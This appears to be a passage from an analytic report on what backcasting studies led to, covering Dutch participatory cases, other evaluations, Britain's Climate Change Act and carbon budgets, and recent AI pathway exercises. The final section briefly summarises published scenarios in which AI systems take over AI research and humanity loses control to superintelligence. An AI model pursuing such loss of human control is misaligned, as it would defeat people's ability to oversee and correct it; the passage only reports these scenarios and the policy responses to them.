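Comparing the cases gives only weak evidence, but the evidence within each case is often better. Quist followed people, proposals and budgets from one project to the next. For Profetas, he could name the people who took the subject from the protein study to NWO. Scientists in other countries knew about the same problems with meat, but those countries had no comparable programme. This makes it more likely that the study influenced the Dutch programme, although countries differ in many other ways.

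Quist also decided in several cases not to credit a study with an effect he could easily have claimed for it. For example, he accepted that Siemens's intelligent front door had nothing to do with the household study, even though it resembled part of a vision. Counting every similar activity would have made the reported effects much larger.

Quist's decision to include a failure was more useful than the problems with the comparison suggest. The most reliable findings concern what is not enough for follow-up and what is not necessary for it. Both successful studies had varied participants, new insights and a well-applied method, so if Quist had examined only those two, he could have concluded that these features lead to follow-up. The failed household study had all three as well, which shows that they are not enough, although one failure cannot show what a successful study needs. The successes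 also show that a study can have considerable follow-up without giving every participant much influence.

The positive findings are better treated as suggestions. Quist turned them into guidelines, advising organisers to give influence to committed key participants, ask them for money or expertise, seek support from top managers, involve possible vision champions and plan for follow-up. Most of this advice is sensible and carries little risk. His advice against keeping several visions in one study is riskier, because it closes off alternatives early. Transition management deliberately kept several open. Three cases with such different budgets aren't enough to say which approach is better.

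### Niches, after about €4 million

Quist's main conclusion is that backcasting can lead to substantial follow-up but does not do so automatically. Even the successful studies had produced only niches, or sets of related niches, after five to ten years. He saw these as first steps towards the changes described in the visions, with no guarantee that the rest would follow in the next 30 to 40 years.

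He also reported early signs of institutionalisation, sometimes generously. He called the launch of Valess and the trials of meat alternatives in canteens clear examples, although a new product or a trial may disappear long before people accept it as normal. The rules for eastern Winterswijk are a much better example because they changed what planners encouraged.

After hearing the results at a meeting in autumn 2006, an official from the Ministry of the Environment argued that they were "too little and too limited" for two studies that had cost about €2 million each. Niches after eight years looked small compared with the complete system changes that the STD programme had envisaged.

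Quist answered that one of the programme's main purposes had been to build knowledge for sustainable alternatives. In his view, the government had paid for this knowledge and then done too little to help new products reach the market. He contrasted this with Germany's support for renewable energy. He also thought it much too simple to expect a food system to transform itself after a study with a limited budget.

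Quist's reply is fair about research, since the STD programme was meant to get scientists and companies working on new technologies. But he also concedes that the studies did not persuade the government to take the next step, even though five ministries backed the programme. Neither the official nor Quist compared the results with what the same €4 million would have achieved as ordinary research grants or subsidies for new products, so we can't tell whether the money was well spent.

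### The 2011 article and later work

The findings reappeared in several publications. Quist (2008) presented the impacts after ten years and their relevance to policy in *Backcasting for Sustainability in the Netherlands*, at a conference in Seville. *Impact and Spin-off of Participatory Backcasting after Ten Years* (2009), a paper for a conference in Utrecht, has nearly the same title as the 2011 journal article by Quist and colleagues. Readers who find these titles separately could easily mistake them for independent follow-ups.

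The 2011 article keeps the thesis's main conclusion in its subtitle, "from vision to niche". Quist wrote it with Thissen and Vergragt, his supervisors, and in *Research Profile* he lists it as a publication on food and land-use backcasting, under the same line of research as his dissertation. The article therefore restates the thesis's central finding for journal readers and is not an independent check on it.

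Quist had recommended that researchers follow up more studies, over longer periods and in other countries. In the wider field of participatory work on sustainability, Musch and von Streit (2020) compared 31 studies and wrote that empirical analyses of the link between process and impact "remain the exception". The backcasting method was still unsettled when Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, proposed a design framework as a step towards a users' guide. As long as organisers mean different things by backcasting, two studies' results may differ because of the method, the funding or the setting. Quist faced the same difficulty with his three cases.

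## What other follow-up studies of backcasting found

Apart from Coenen's three-year check, the evaluations that Quist reviewed in 2007 were done too early to show whether companies and ministries would act on a study's results. Pesch and Quist (2010) wrote in *Sustainable innovation backcasting and participatory decision making* that empirical research had found promising effects and spin-off, but they cited only Quist's 2007 thesis for this.

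### The STD programme after three years

In a 2000 report, Coenen examined what had come of the STD programme's studies three years after they ended. The report's Dutch title means roughly "STD illustration processes, to be continued?", where "illustration process" is the programme's term for one of its studies. Quist cites the report as evidence that the amount of follow-up varied between studies, and adds that many of the projects, though not all, affected research agendas.

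The programme's own office published the report. By then the programme had moved into a second phase, DTO-KOV, which was supposed to pass on the knowledge from the first studies and get organisations to adopt it. DTO-KOV also hired the research institute RAND Europe to evaluate two of its "learning-by-doing" projects. *Evaluatie van twee LBD-projecten van DTO-KOV* (van de Riet, Vader and van het Loo, 2000) reports that evaluation. An office with this task has good records and contacts but also an interest in finding that people are using the results. Neither evaluation could show what would remain after the programme closed in 2001.

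Judging by Quist's later findings, an evaluator in 2000 would have seen that Profetas and the eight Winterswijk projects had just begun and that DSM was still developing its protein ingredient. The evaluator could have reported correctly that both studies had led to follow-up, but would probably have been too optimistic about the companies, several of which later withdrew or postponed their plans. The evaluator also could not have known about the detailed plan for eastern Winterswijk, which dates from 2005.

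A follow-up after three years would have been enough for the household study, since its participants had written their last proposal by 2001. An early check can therefore show whether research money and new alliances followed, but it comes too early to find most products and rules.

### The COOL climate dialogue

COOL (Climate OptiOns for the Long term) is the best documented of the other Dutch cases. It ran from 1999 to 2001, and a national research programme on climate change paid for it. The organisers asked how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 50 to 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, and held separate dialogues on the Netherlands, Europe and the world. The Dutch dialogue had four groups, on industry and energy, housing and construction, traffic and transport, and agriculture and food. In all three dialogues, people with different interests drew up images of the future and worked backwards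 from them.

The participants had far more control than those in Quist's three cases. They represented their usual interests, but the organisers asked them to work as policy analysts, with scientists and the project team as their support staff. They had the decisive say over the agenda, the use of scientific information and the course of the discussion. The Dutch groups had the most freedom. The organisers assumed that people who controlled the process would be more committed to its results.

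Hisschemöller and Mol (2002), in *Evaluating the COOL Dialogues*, describe how the project evaluated itself. Participants received a short questionnaire at each meeting. Afterwards, members of the project team wrote a report on the meeting, asked the chair for impressions, and discussed the meeting among themselves. They also used this information to help struggling groups. This is a sensible way to run a dialogue, but it makes the evaluation less independent, because the evaluators helped produce the results they were judging. Three outside reviewers commented on the evaluation plan.

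The evaluators adapted a diagram by Thissen, who later supervised Quist's thesis, and Twaalfhoven. It follows a policy study from its inputs, through the work itself, to the results, how people use them and the effects of that use. Each stage has its own standard of success. Good inputs are necessary for good results but do not guarantee them, since outside events and how well the group gets along also matter.

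COOL's research questions mostly concerned the earlier stages. The evaluators asked whether people were willing to take part, what they contributed and whether they felt committed to the results. They also asked whether, during the dialogue, participants used the scientific information they received, and how they coped with climate policy being made at three levels. None of these questions addressed whether a ministry later used the dialogue's results.

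This fits the evaluation's purpose, which was to learn how to organise later projects and make them more useful for climate policy, according to PBL's *Climate OptiOns for the Long-term (COOL) Evaluating the Dialogues*, a summary published with the report in December 2002. The evaluators had about a year after the dialogues ended, which is enough time to draw lessons about the meetings but not to do a follow-up.

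Marleen van de Kerkhof, who helped write the evaluation plan, published her own study of the Dutch dialogue in 2004. According to Quist, she focused on the discussions and what participants learned, and found that many individuals had changed how they saw the problem. Quist had less information about what happened next. In his overview of Dutch studies, he gave every part of COOL a question mark for follow-up, but in the accompanying text he wrote that the dialogues had led to limited follow-up on their topic. He names no government or company decision that resulted from the dialogues.

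COOL therefore resembles the household study, in which participants also learned something but little changed as a result. The comparison is tentative, because nobody traced what happened to COOL's participants and proposals as Quist did for his three cases. The effects of a dialogue on national climate policy are also harder to trace than those of one on meat alternatives. If a minister adopts a stricter target, dozens of other reports and meetings may have contributed.

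### Canada, ten river basins and a Rotterdam neighbourhood

John Robinson, who had coined the term "energy backcasting", later brought the public into the method and called the result "second generation backcasting". In a trial in the Georgia Basin in western Canada, residents used a computer model to put together a future for the region, looked at the consequences and judged how far these matched what they wanted. They could then change their choices and try again. According to Robinson's 2003 account, which Quist summarises, the benefit is that users learn from this process.

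That is a reasonable aim, and the model has an advantage over a workshop because, before they settle on a vision, people find out that some of their wishes conflict. But people learn this while using the model, and their learning isn't evidence that any council or planning department later decided differently. A follow-up would have to study those bodies rather than the users.

The European water project SCENES held backcasting workshops in ten river basins. *Backcasting as multi-scale governance tool*, a November 2010 conference paper by Van Vliet and Kok, evaluates them. Each was the last of three workshops in its basin, lasted one or two days and involved 15 to 20 people. In the earlier workshops, participants had developed four very different scenarios. In the last one, they split into small groups, one for each scenario, and worked backwards from an objective for 2050 to the actions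 it would require. The organisers then searched the groups' lists for actions that appeared to work in all four scenarios, which they called robust.

Participants and organisers were enthusiastic, despite some difficulties with the process. Several robust actions, meaning those that work in every scenario, appeared in more than one basin. They included better integration of laws and policies, monitoring, financial incentives and education. Van Vliet and Kok think robust actions are likely to work in the real future too. That depends on whether the four scenarios cover what may happen and whether the participants judged the actions correctly. The actions are also very general. It is hard to think of a future in which monitoring or education would be a bad idea, so we learn little from finding them on every list.

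Some of the other proposals were specific enough to check later. Participants wanted the EU to set more precise targets for "good water status" under its Water Framework Directive and to expand payments to farmers for environmental work. In 2010, Van Vliet and Kok could not yet check whether the EU had acted on them. They concluded that backcasting "can be said to facilitate governance" because stakeholders had helped to define the actions. But they had counted only proposals, which are the starting point for Quist's search for effects.

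InContext, another EU-funded project, worked with residents instead of professional representatives. *Combining backcasting and transition management in the community arena*, by Quist, Wittmayer and colleagues, describes its method, which the project tested in the Netherlands, Austria and Germany. The Dutch pilot was in Carnisse, a deprived neighbourhood of Rotterdam. The idea was that residents who became aware of other ways of seeing their situation would also think differently about their own behaviour.

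The method borrows from transition management, in which organisers pick 10 to 15 "frontrunners" for their ideas and their ability to mobilise others. Taking part as individuals rather than representatives of organisations, they agree on a few long-term principles, work back to an agenda and try out parts of it in small experiments. Transition management includes monitoring throughout, mainly to help participants learn, but this can't replace a visit to Carnisse five or ten years later to see which activities still exist and who pays for them. The paper was part of InContext, so it could not provide such a check.

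Quist and colleagues give some longer-term evidence about an earlier kind of local planning. After the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, municipalities in many countries drew up sustainability plans with their residents, known as Local Agenda 21. These plans attracted more citizens than any before them, but they did not get beyond flagship projects. Researchers' explanations were that the processes had no formal power over political decisions, failed to change behaviour, and concentrated on environmental issues while ignoring business. Most of these were not backcasting studies, but they faced the same problem of turning a shared plan into decisions, and they had more than a decade to do it.

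### Do the published cases favour success?

A study that has no effect may never be published, and then nobody can follow it up. It is hard to say how often this happens, but a 2011 workshop on backcasting in Budapest shows how easily cases can disappear. PBL organised the workshop with the Central European University to find out which approaches worked. The contributions remained unpublished until December 2016, when PBL decided they were relevant enough to publish because governments had become interested in planning for the United Nations' new development goals.

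PBL's reason was unrelated to how well the 15 cases had turned out, so this is not an example of bias towards success. But PBL missed an opportunity to ask each of the organisers what had happened in the five years since the workshop. Instead, it published the contributions with only marginal updates.

Quist's overview of Dutch studies is a better guide, because it includes cases he did not choose to investigate. The table below tallies his provisional grades. A study with at least one plus sign counts as having some follow-up, even if Quist added a question mark.

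| Group of studies | Number | Some follow-up | Little or none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STD programme, first period | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| SusHouse and a related study of paint | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COOL | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DLO agricultural research | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

Half of the 22 studies had some follow-up. The share would be 86% if all eight unknown studies had some too, and 36% if none of them did and the three pluses with question marks were also wrong. This range is too wide to give a success rate, but it shows that the protein and Winterswijk studies, the only ones with three pluses, were far from typical.

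The true figure is probably in the lower part of the range. The overview leaves out unfinished studies, including any that collapsed because the participants lost interest. It also leaves out the seven SusHouse studies in other countries, where Quist thought follow-up was limited and came mostly from the researchers themselves. Some of the good grades were also given very early. DLO's programme on crops ended late in 2005, little more than a year before Quist published his thesis, and he described its follow-up as continuing or only just starting.

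Reports from companies raise a similar problem. Quist writes that Ikea, the carpet maker Interface and Scandic hotels successfully applied a Swedish form of backcasting called The Natural Step. Top managers commit themselves first, and then as many employees as possible suggest how the company could become sustainable. Companies can act on their own plans without waiting for a research council, so they are a promising place to look for effects. But "applied successfully" may mean only that they completed the steps. Quist cites Holmberg, whose description of the method he uses, and a book about companies that had adopted it. Such a book is less likely to include companies that tried the method and gave up.

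Many of the evaluators were also close to the work, so people who believed in backcasting wrote most of what is known about its results. Partidario organised the paint studies and then evaluated them. John Grin of the University of Amsterdam commented on COOL's evaluation plan, co-wrote the 2006 evaluation of DLO's crop programme and sat with Robinson on the committee for Quist's thesis. Specialists in a small field normally review each other's work, and this doesn't mean that their findings are wrong.

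Academics have some reason to publish failures as well as successes. The household study is one of the best documented cases because Quist needed a failure for his comparison, and COOL's evaluators had promised their funder lessons about the method whatever the outcome. A ministry or consultancy has less to gain from describing a vision that nobody took up. Published cases therefore probably make backcasting look more effective than it is, but nobody has measured by how much.

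### How well Quist's factors hold up

Participants controlled the process in COOL, which was not the case in any study in Quist's comparison. As far as Quist could tell, COOL's follow-up was limited. This suggests that giving participants control is not enough to make them act on the results. Control may still help, since COOL was also a research project and covered a much broader subject, and either of these could explain the limited follow-up.

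It is less clear what COOL implies for joint learning, which Quist thought important. In *Making a difference*, Van de Kerkhof (2006) used the dialogue to question whether participants should seek consensus, which was the dominant approach in environmental policy. She preferred deliberation. In *A dialogue approach to enhance learning for sustainability*, she says organisers should make sure that nobody rules out an issue or point of view before the group has examined it, rather than push people towards one solution.

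Quist and Van de Kerkhof disagree less than they seem to, because Quist did not require participants to share an opinion. He also counted what he called congruent learning, in which people have different views but see no conflict between them, for instance because each expects to gain, as with the Winterswijk maps. A group can argue openly and still find something that several members are willing to pay for. Van de Kerkhof's advice may produce a better analysis, while Quist asked who would act on it afterwards.

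The disappointing results of Local Agenda 21 support what Quist found about institutional protection. Residents took part in large numbers, but the processes gave them no say in formal decisions. However, Pesch and Quist point out that the people with enough influence to change the rules usually depend on the existing ones. The Dutch Ministry of Agriculture, for example, first helped to fund meat alternatives and later withdrew its support. A new idea may need backing from powerful organisations to get started, but the same organisations may stop it once it threatens their interests.

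In transition management, by contrast, organisers choose participants mainly for their ideas and their ability to mobilise others. A position in the established hierarchy matters less, though it can help with money and legitimacy. The organisers expect the group's vision to conflict with vested interests and want that conflict to be public. This could avoid the dependence that Pesch and Quist describe, but it gives up some of the protection that both of Quist's successful studies had. Follow-ups of Carnisse and the other two InContext pilots would help test which approach lasts longer.

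Quist's clearest support comes from the differences between groups of studies. The STD programme explicitly aimed to get people to act, and eight of its first twelve studies had at least some follow-up. SusHouse and COOL were research projects, and Quist describes their follow-up as limited. This difference makes sense because people use backcasting for different purposes. Quist and colleagues distinguish studies that work out what a target would require, studies of how change could happen, studies meant to produce an action plan and commitment to it, and workshops that use backcasting to stimulate ideas. Only organisers who want an action plan have promised that anyone will act. The others may have achieved their aims even if they produced only a report.

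The STD programme also had more money and the support of five ministries, so its better record could have several causes. If Quist's grades for them are right, its studies of sustainable offices and closed greenhouses led to little, despite that support and the programme's planning for follow-up.

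## Britain's 2050 climate target: working back from an end state under a legal duty

Quist's Dutch cases ended with proposals that ministries, companies and farmers were free to ignore. In Britain, by contrast, the government has had a legal duty since 2008 to meet an emissions target for 2050 and to set limits along the way. A committee of experts calculates those limits by working back from the target, and its results go into a legal procedure with deadlines.

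### How far this counts as backcasting

The British procedure works back from a goal, as backcasting does, but it hardly describes the future it is meant to bring about. Its end state is a level of national greenhouse gas emissions in 2050, measured against 1990, and people could live in very different ways at that level. The procedure most resembles Robinson's energy backcasting of the 1980s.

Experts proposed Britain's 2050 target and the limits with the help of models. Companies, officials and public interest groups did not have to agree on a shared vision, so the process was not participatory backcasting. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, the advisory body that first proposed a target for 2050, summarised possible futures in four scenarios, according to the Open University's *Why sustainable energy matters*. Such scenarios can show several ways to meet a target without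 requiring anyone to choose one.

The limits also depend partly on looking forward from the present. When setting them, ministers and their advisers must consider technology, the economy, public finances, fuel poverty and energy supplies, as well as climate science. Each limit is therefore a compromise between what the 2050 target requires and what looks feasible now. Höjer and Mattsson recommended a similar combination of backcasting and forecasting.

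### From advice to law

In *Royal Commission calls for transformation in the UK's use of energy* (2000), the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution advised the country to plan for a 60% cut in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels over the next 50 years. The commission started from a proposed limit on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which a summary circulated by Jones (2000) gives as 550 parts per million, twice the pre-industrial level. It presented the 60% cut as Britain's contribution to a global effort.

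Civil servants in the Inter-departmental Analysts Group then studied the options for such a cut and their costs. They drew on MARKAL, a computer model that finds the cheapest mix of energy technologies within a given emissions limit. In September 2002, a minister told Parliament that the government would reply to the commission when it published its energy white paper (Hansard, 2002). The white paper came out in 2003 and committed the government to the 60% cut, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. IPPR's *2050 Vision* dates the government's adoption of the target to 2000, which is too early.

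| Year | Step | Target for 2050, compared with 1990 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Royal Commission's report | 60% less carbon dioxide | advice |
| 2003 | Energy white paper | 60% less carbon dioxide | government policy |
| 2008 | Climate Change Act | at least 80% less of all greenhouse gases | law |
| 2019 | Change to the Act's target | net zero greenhouse gases | law |

The target was government policy for five years before it became law. *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) describes the intervening years. Tony Blair put climate change on the agenda of the G8 summit that Britain hosted in 2005. That year the Conservatives launched a motion calling for a climate change act, and more than 400 MPs signed it. Their new leader, David Cameron, thought environmental policy would make the party more electable. Friends of the Earth collected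 about 130,000 signatures for a bill, and David Miliband, the environment secretary, wanted to make his mark with one. Only three MPs voted against the bill.

The draft bill contained the old 60% goal. IPPR, a think tank, argued that newer climate science meant countries like Britain needed to cut emissions by at least 80% to keep warming below 2°C. The new Committee on Climate Change, now called the Climate Change Committee, also recommended 80%. It had calculated Britain's fair share of a worldwide effort that would have a 50% chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

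In 2018 Fankhauser and colleagues suggested that a net zero target should be added by 2020. Parliament adopted one in 2019, under the Conservative prime minister Theresa May. Net zero means that in 2050 Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits, for instance by planting trees. Ministers could tighten the target by order, without a new act, because the existing wording was "at least 80%".

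### Working back to the seventh carbon budget

A carbon budget is a legal limit on the country's total emissions over five years. The Committee recommends each one, and Parliament approves it about 12 years before it begins. A politician told Fankhauser and colleagues that this lead time makes MPs worry less about the immediate effect on their constituents. It also gives investors early notice.

The seventh budget covers 2038 to 2042, so its middle year is ten years before the net zero date. The 2050 target does not determine how large the budget should be, since emissions could reach net zero by many routes. The fifth budget requires emissions around 2030 to be 57% below their 1990 level. A straight line from there to net zero would give a cut of just under 80% in 2040. The Committee advised 87%, partly because Parliament had set the fifth budget when the 2050 target was still an 80% cut.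 Beament writes in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040* that the official advice was based on which cuts were deliverable and cost-effective. According to the Committee, households would have to install heat pumps instead of new boilers, switch to electric vehicles and eat less meat and dairy.

Fankhauser and colleagues put 2016 emissions at 466 million tonnes, 41% below 1990, so the 1990 figure was about 790 million. An 87% cut leaves 13% of that, or roughly 100 million tonnes a year and about 510 million over five years. This is only an estimate of the legal limit, because it relies on older statistics.

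The law also set the timetable. The deadline for the budget was 30 June 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee had been examining the advice since September 2025. The government proposed a cut of about 87% on 2 June, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*. MPs approved it later that month, by a comfortable majority according to Holder's *'A decisive moment'*. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens voted for it, and the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it.

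Officials promised a delivery plan as soon as practicable after Parliament approved the carbon budget. MPs therefore voted on it before they knew how the government intended to meet it. The Environmental Audit Committee had already warned that decisions such as airport expansion made net zero look like a "conditional ambition rather than a binding national obligation".

### What people who worked with the Act told researchers

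Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed 33 people for their report, including politicians, officials, members and staff of the Committee, company representatives, campaigners and academics. They tried to balance parties, industries and views, and to cover the whole decade since 2008, but most interviewees supported action on climate change and only two were what the researchers call climate sceptics. Some had helped to create the Act or served on the Committee, so they were judging their own work, as some of Quist's interviewees were. The European Climate Foundation, which promotes ambitious climate policy, paid for the study.

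Most interviewees thought the Act had improved political debate. The Committee's annual reports and the five-yearly budgets regularly put climate change on ministers' agendas, and opposition MPs now had analysis they could trust. Interviewees thought the Act had most influenced core climate policy, such as support for renewable energy, electricity market reform and nuclear power. Two thought it had hardly affected the housing ministry. Interviewees disagreed about its influence on airports and shale gas. The government had asked the Committee for advice on both, but local issues such as noise and jobs dominated the debate.

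The interviewees gave the Act most credit for changes in the power sector, where low-carbon sources rose from 20% of British electricity in 2008 to 45% in 2016. They agreed that without the Act there would have been much more coal and gas. One said the change was "100 per cent" due to the Act and the thinking around it, while others also credited the European Union's renewable energy target. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) write that the Committee's recommendations played a key role in shaping the Electricity Market Reform of 2013.

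The effect on total emissions is less certain. Emissions were falling long before 2008, as power stations replaced coal with gas and heavy industry declined, and the financial crisis reduced them further. The second budget, for 2013 to 2017, required a cut of 31% from 1990 levels, but by 2016 emissions were 41% below those levels. A limit that loose can't have forced the reduction, although companies may have invested because they expected tighter limits later.

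Three years later, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) published the interview study as a journal article, *The impact of strategic climate legislation*. Like the 2011 article on Quist's cases, it is not a second follow-up. It reports that interviewees disagreed about whether the Act gave enough policy certainty and protection against backsliding.

LSE's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), a similar study based on 73 interviews in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, is also fairly positive about these laws. But all three countries have one, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

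### Accepted targets and rejected measures

By 2018 Britain was not on course to meet its fourth and fifth carbon budgets, which together cover 2023 to 2032. The Committee had pointed out the gap between targets and policies year after year. A former political adviser told Fankhauser and colleagues that the government supported the Act but had "got rid of almost all the policies designed to implement it". The Act set no deadline for the government's plan to meet the fifth budget, and ministers took 15 months to publish it. Companies could be fairly sure of the 2030 target but not of the subsidies for solar power or carbon capture, on which they base their investment decisions.

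The Act contains no penalties for a government that falls behind. Campaigners can ask a court to review its decisions, though those interviewed in 2018 expected such a case to be difficult and expensive. Campaigners have since won twice, in 2022 and 2024, when the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful. The rulings obliged ministers only to write better plans, not to carry out measures such as insulating houses or replacing boilers.

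Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, measured the government's response to the Committee's advice more systematically. The Committee made 700 recommendations in its annual progress reports between 2009 and 2020, and the researchers classified the government's written replies to 592 of them as accepting, rejecting or non-committal. The government accepted 23%. A CAST briefing on the same research, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), adds that only 2% of the accepted recommendations were accepted in full, which would be about three.

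| Recommendations on | Replies | Accepted | Non-committal | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cutting emissions | 484 | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| adapting to climate change | 108 | 27% | 24% | 49% |

A written reply is an imperfect measure of influence, because a ministry can accept advice without acting on it, or reject it and later adopt a similar policy under another name. Dudley and colleagues say that someone still needs to check how many of the accepted recommendations the government carried out.

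Still, the government has followed the Committee's advice much more closely on the budgets than on its other recommendations. Parliament enacted the first three budgets as the Committee had recommended, the government kept the fourth after a review, and it proposed the seventh in line with the Committee's advice. This is partly because ministers must by law set a budget by a fixed date but only have to reply to the recommendations. Timing probably matters too, since a limit for 2040 causes a minister little trouble today, whereas a rule about boilers annoys people before the next election. Among the recommendations, Dudley and colleagues similarly found that the government was more likely to accept those without numerical targets.

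They also found that the government was nearly five times as likely to accept a recommendation on adaptation if the Committee had made it before. A permanent body can keep repeating its advice until a minister is ready to listen. Quist's studies depended on a few individuals to keep repeating the advice, and nobody did so for the household study after 2001.

### The Committee in Parliament

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, also studied how politicians used the Committee's work from 2008 to 2018. They found that the Committee mainly supplied information that politicians trusted, and they saw little sign that governments used its work merely to justify decisions they had already made.

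That had changed in debates about net zero between March 2023 and March 2025. In a follow-up study of these debates in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026) found that government members mostly cited the Committee to support investment in fossil fuels and justify policy reversals, while the opposition cited it to point out what the government had failed to do. The researchers still consider its influence substantial, because most speakers treated its analysis as authoritative. But governments could quote it selectively, and some politicians had begun to challenge its authority. How often MPs mention an adviser is therefore a poor guide to whether they follow the advice.

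### Proposals to repeal the Act

In 2015 the leaders of the main parties jointly promised to honour the Act. Even the critics of the Act whom Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed thought that only about 25 MPs, or a few more, would vote against it. Several academics had already written that the consensus was weakening, and their view proved more accurate.

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that her party would repeal the Act if it won a majority at the next general election. Ward (2025) disputes her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. In September 2026 the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to ask the Commons to abolish both the Act and the Committee, but the party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposes the plan, suggests in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched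 earth policy* that the reason may have been procedural, since Bowie had just joined the shadow cabinet and such bills are for backbenchers.

The party's policy did not change. *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR* (Self, 2026) reports that on 27 November Badenoch said nobody could stand as a Conservative candidate without agreeing to support repeal of the Act and the 2050 target. This applies to sitting MPs too. Reform UK also promises to end net zero policies. In *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws as start to bonfire*, Lynch quotes Reform's Treasury spokesman, Robert Jenrick, who listed "the net-zero order" among inherited EU laws to repeal. He did not explain which order he meant, and the 2050 target is British law.

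The Act remains in force for now, and the Committee continues to advise. In June 2026 it recommended faster electrification as the best way to lower energy bills, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026).

### Analysis, law or political agreement?

The analysis was available from 2000, and the government accepted its main conclusion in 2003. Parliament passed the law only after an election, a public campaign and a contest between the parties over who was greener, so expert advice alone doesn't explain why Britain has a binding target. The advice did influence the target's level, which might have stayed at 60% if nobody had redone the calculation.

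Political agreement best explains why the Act passed. Fankhauser and colleagues think it unlikely that Parliament would have passed the same law with such unanimity at any time in the following decade. They also argue that the Act then helped preserve the agreement, because nearly every MP had voted for it and the parties did not want to go back on their votes. This makes it hard to separate the law's effect from that of the consensus behind it.

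The most useful evidence comes from times when people in power disagreed with the policy. In 2011 the Treasury led the opposition within government to the fourth carbon budget. George Osborne, the chancellor, told his party that Britain would not save the planet "by putting our country out of business". Parliament still passed the budget at the recommended level. The opponents won only a later review, which left the level unchanged in 2014. Owen Paterson, a climate sceptic, became environment secretary in 2012, but his department still published the climate adaptation programme that the Act required. A former civil servant said officials could tell reluctant ministers "it's the law in the country".

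In these cases the legal duty probably made a difference that the analysis alone would not have made. The Dutch Ministry of Agriculture could drop meat alternatives in 2006 without breaking any law. But the Liberal Democrats, who were in the British government in 2011, may have saved the fourth budget for political reasons. The duty also protected budgets and plans much better than it protected the policies needed to meet them.

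The legal duty is a stronger form of what Quist calls institutional protection, because it doesn't depend on a particular minister or director. But a majority in Parliament can repeal the Act. If that happens, researchers could compare what survives, such as wind farms and electricity contracts, with what stops. This would be better evidence of the Act's effect than more interviews with the people who created it, although a government that repealed the Act would probably change many other policies too.

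## What AI pathway exercises have led to so far, and what they could achieve

An AI pathway exercise is a scenario, contest, workshop or plan that sets out steps from the present to a future with advanced AI. Few such exercises are backcasting studies. The exercises discussed here all date from 2022 or later. Quist went back to the protein study about eight years after it ended, which is longer than any of these exercises has existed, so any effects so far are early ones, such as public attention, new projects or a change in how one company works.

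### A forecast, a contest and a plan

The best-known exercise is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small American research organisation, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. It describes how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more capable than people within about three years. They started from the present and worked forward one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote an ending in which the outcome is disastrous, then a more hopeful one that branches off from the same story when the leading company slows down.

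*AI 2027* is a forecast scenario and not a backcast, even though one of its endings is fairly good. It was meant to predict accurately, and it recommends neither ending.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. That shows it reached someone with a great deal of authority, but not that he acted differently afterwards. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi still measured progress against it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and judged that AI research was several months ahead of its timeline. That is a sensible use of a forecast, but it shows only that the scenario still gets attention. Better evidence of influence would be a budget or rule whose documents cite the scenario, or an official who could explain which decision it changed.

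The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, came closer to backcasting. In 2022 it held a worldbuilding contest, with up to $100,000 in prizes, for descriptions of a good future in 2045. The institute required that, in this future, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) had existed for at least five years and the world was not a dystopia. Entrants wrote a timeline of events from 2022 to 2045, along with short stories and other material.

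The contest thus had both a desired future and a route to it, although entrants could write the route forwards. But it gave nobody the task of following the route. Prizes went to good descriptions, and entrants could win without any influence over the events in their timelines. In 2023 the institute made a podcast series, *Imagine a World*, with creators of winning entries. Quist would have counted this as follow-up, although it publicized the ideas without putting any of them into practice.

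*A Narrow Path* is a plan for reaching a chosen outcome, in which humanity benefits from AI without losing control to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, published it with three co-authors in October 2024. In the first of three phases, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, through bans on the most dangerous kinds of development and a licensing system. They would then create international institutions stable enough to keep these rules in force. People would develop much more powerful AI only after that, and under human control.

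Each phase creates the conditions for the next, so the plan has much of the logic of a backcast. Like the energy backcasting of the 1980s, it was desk work addressed to governments, and its writers could not take any of the main steps themselves.

ControlAI has continued to campaign for similar rules. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Their support goes further than Vance's remark because they publicly took a position that others can hold them to, but it did not commit them to a particular bill or budget. How much the written plan contributed is also unclear, since a campaign group would probably have asked politicians for such rules without one.

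### Workshops that resemble participatory backcasting

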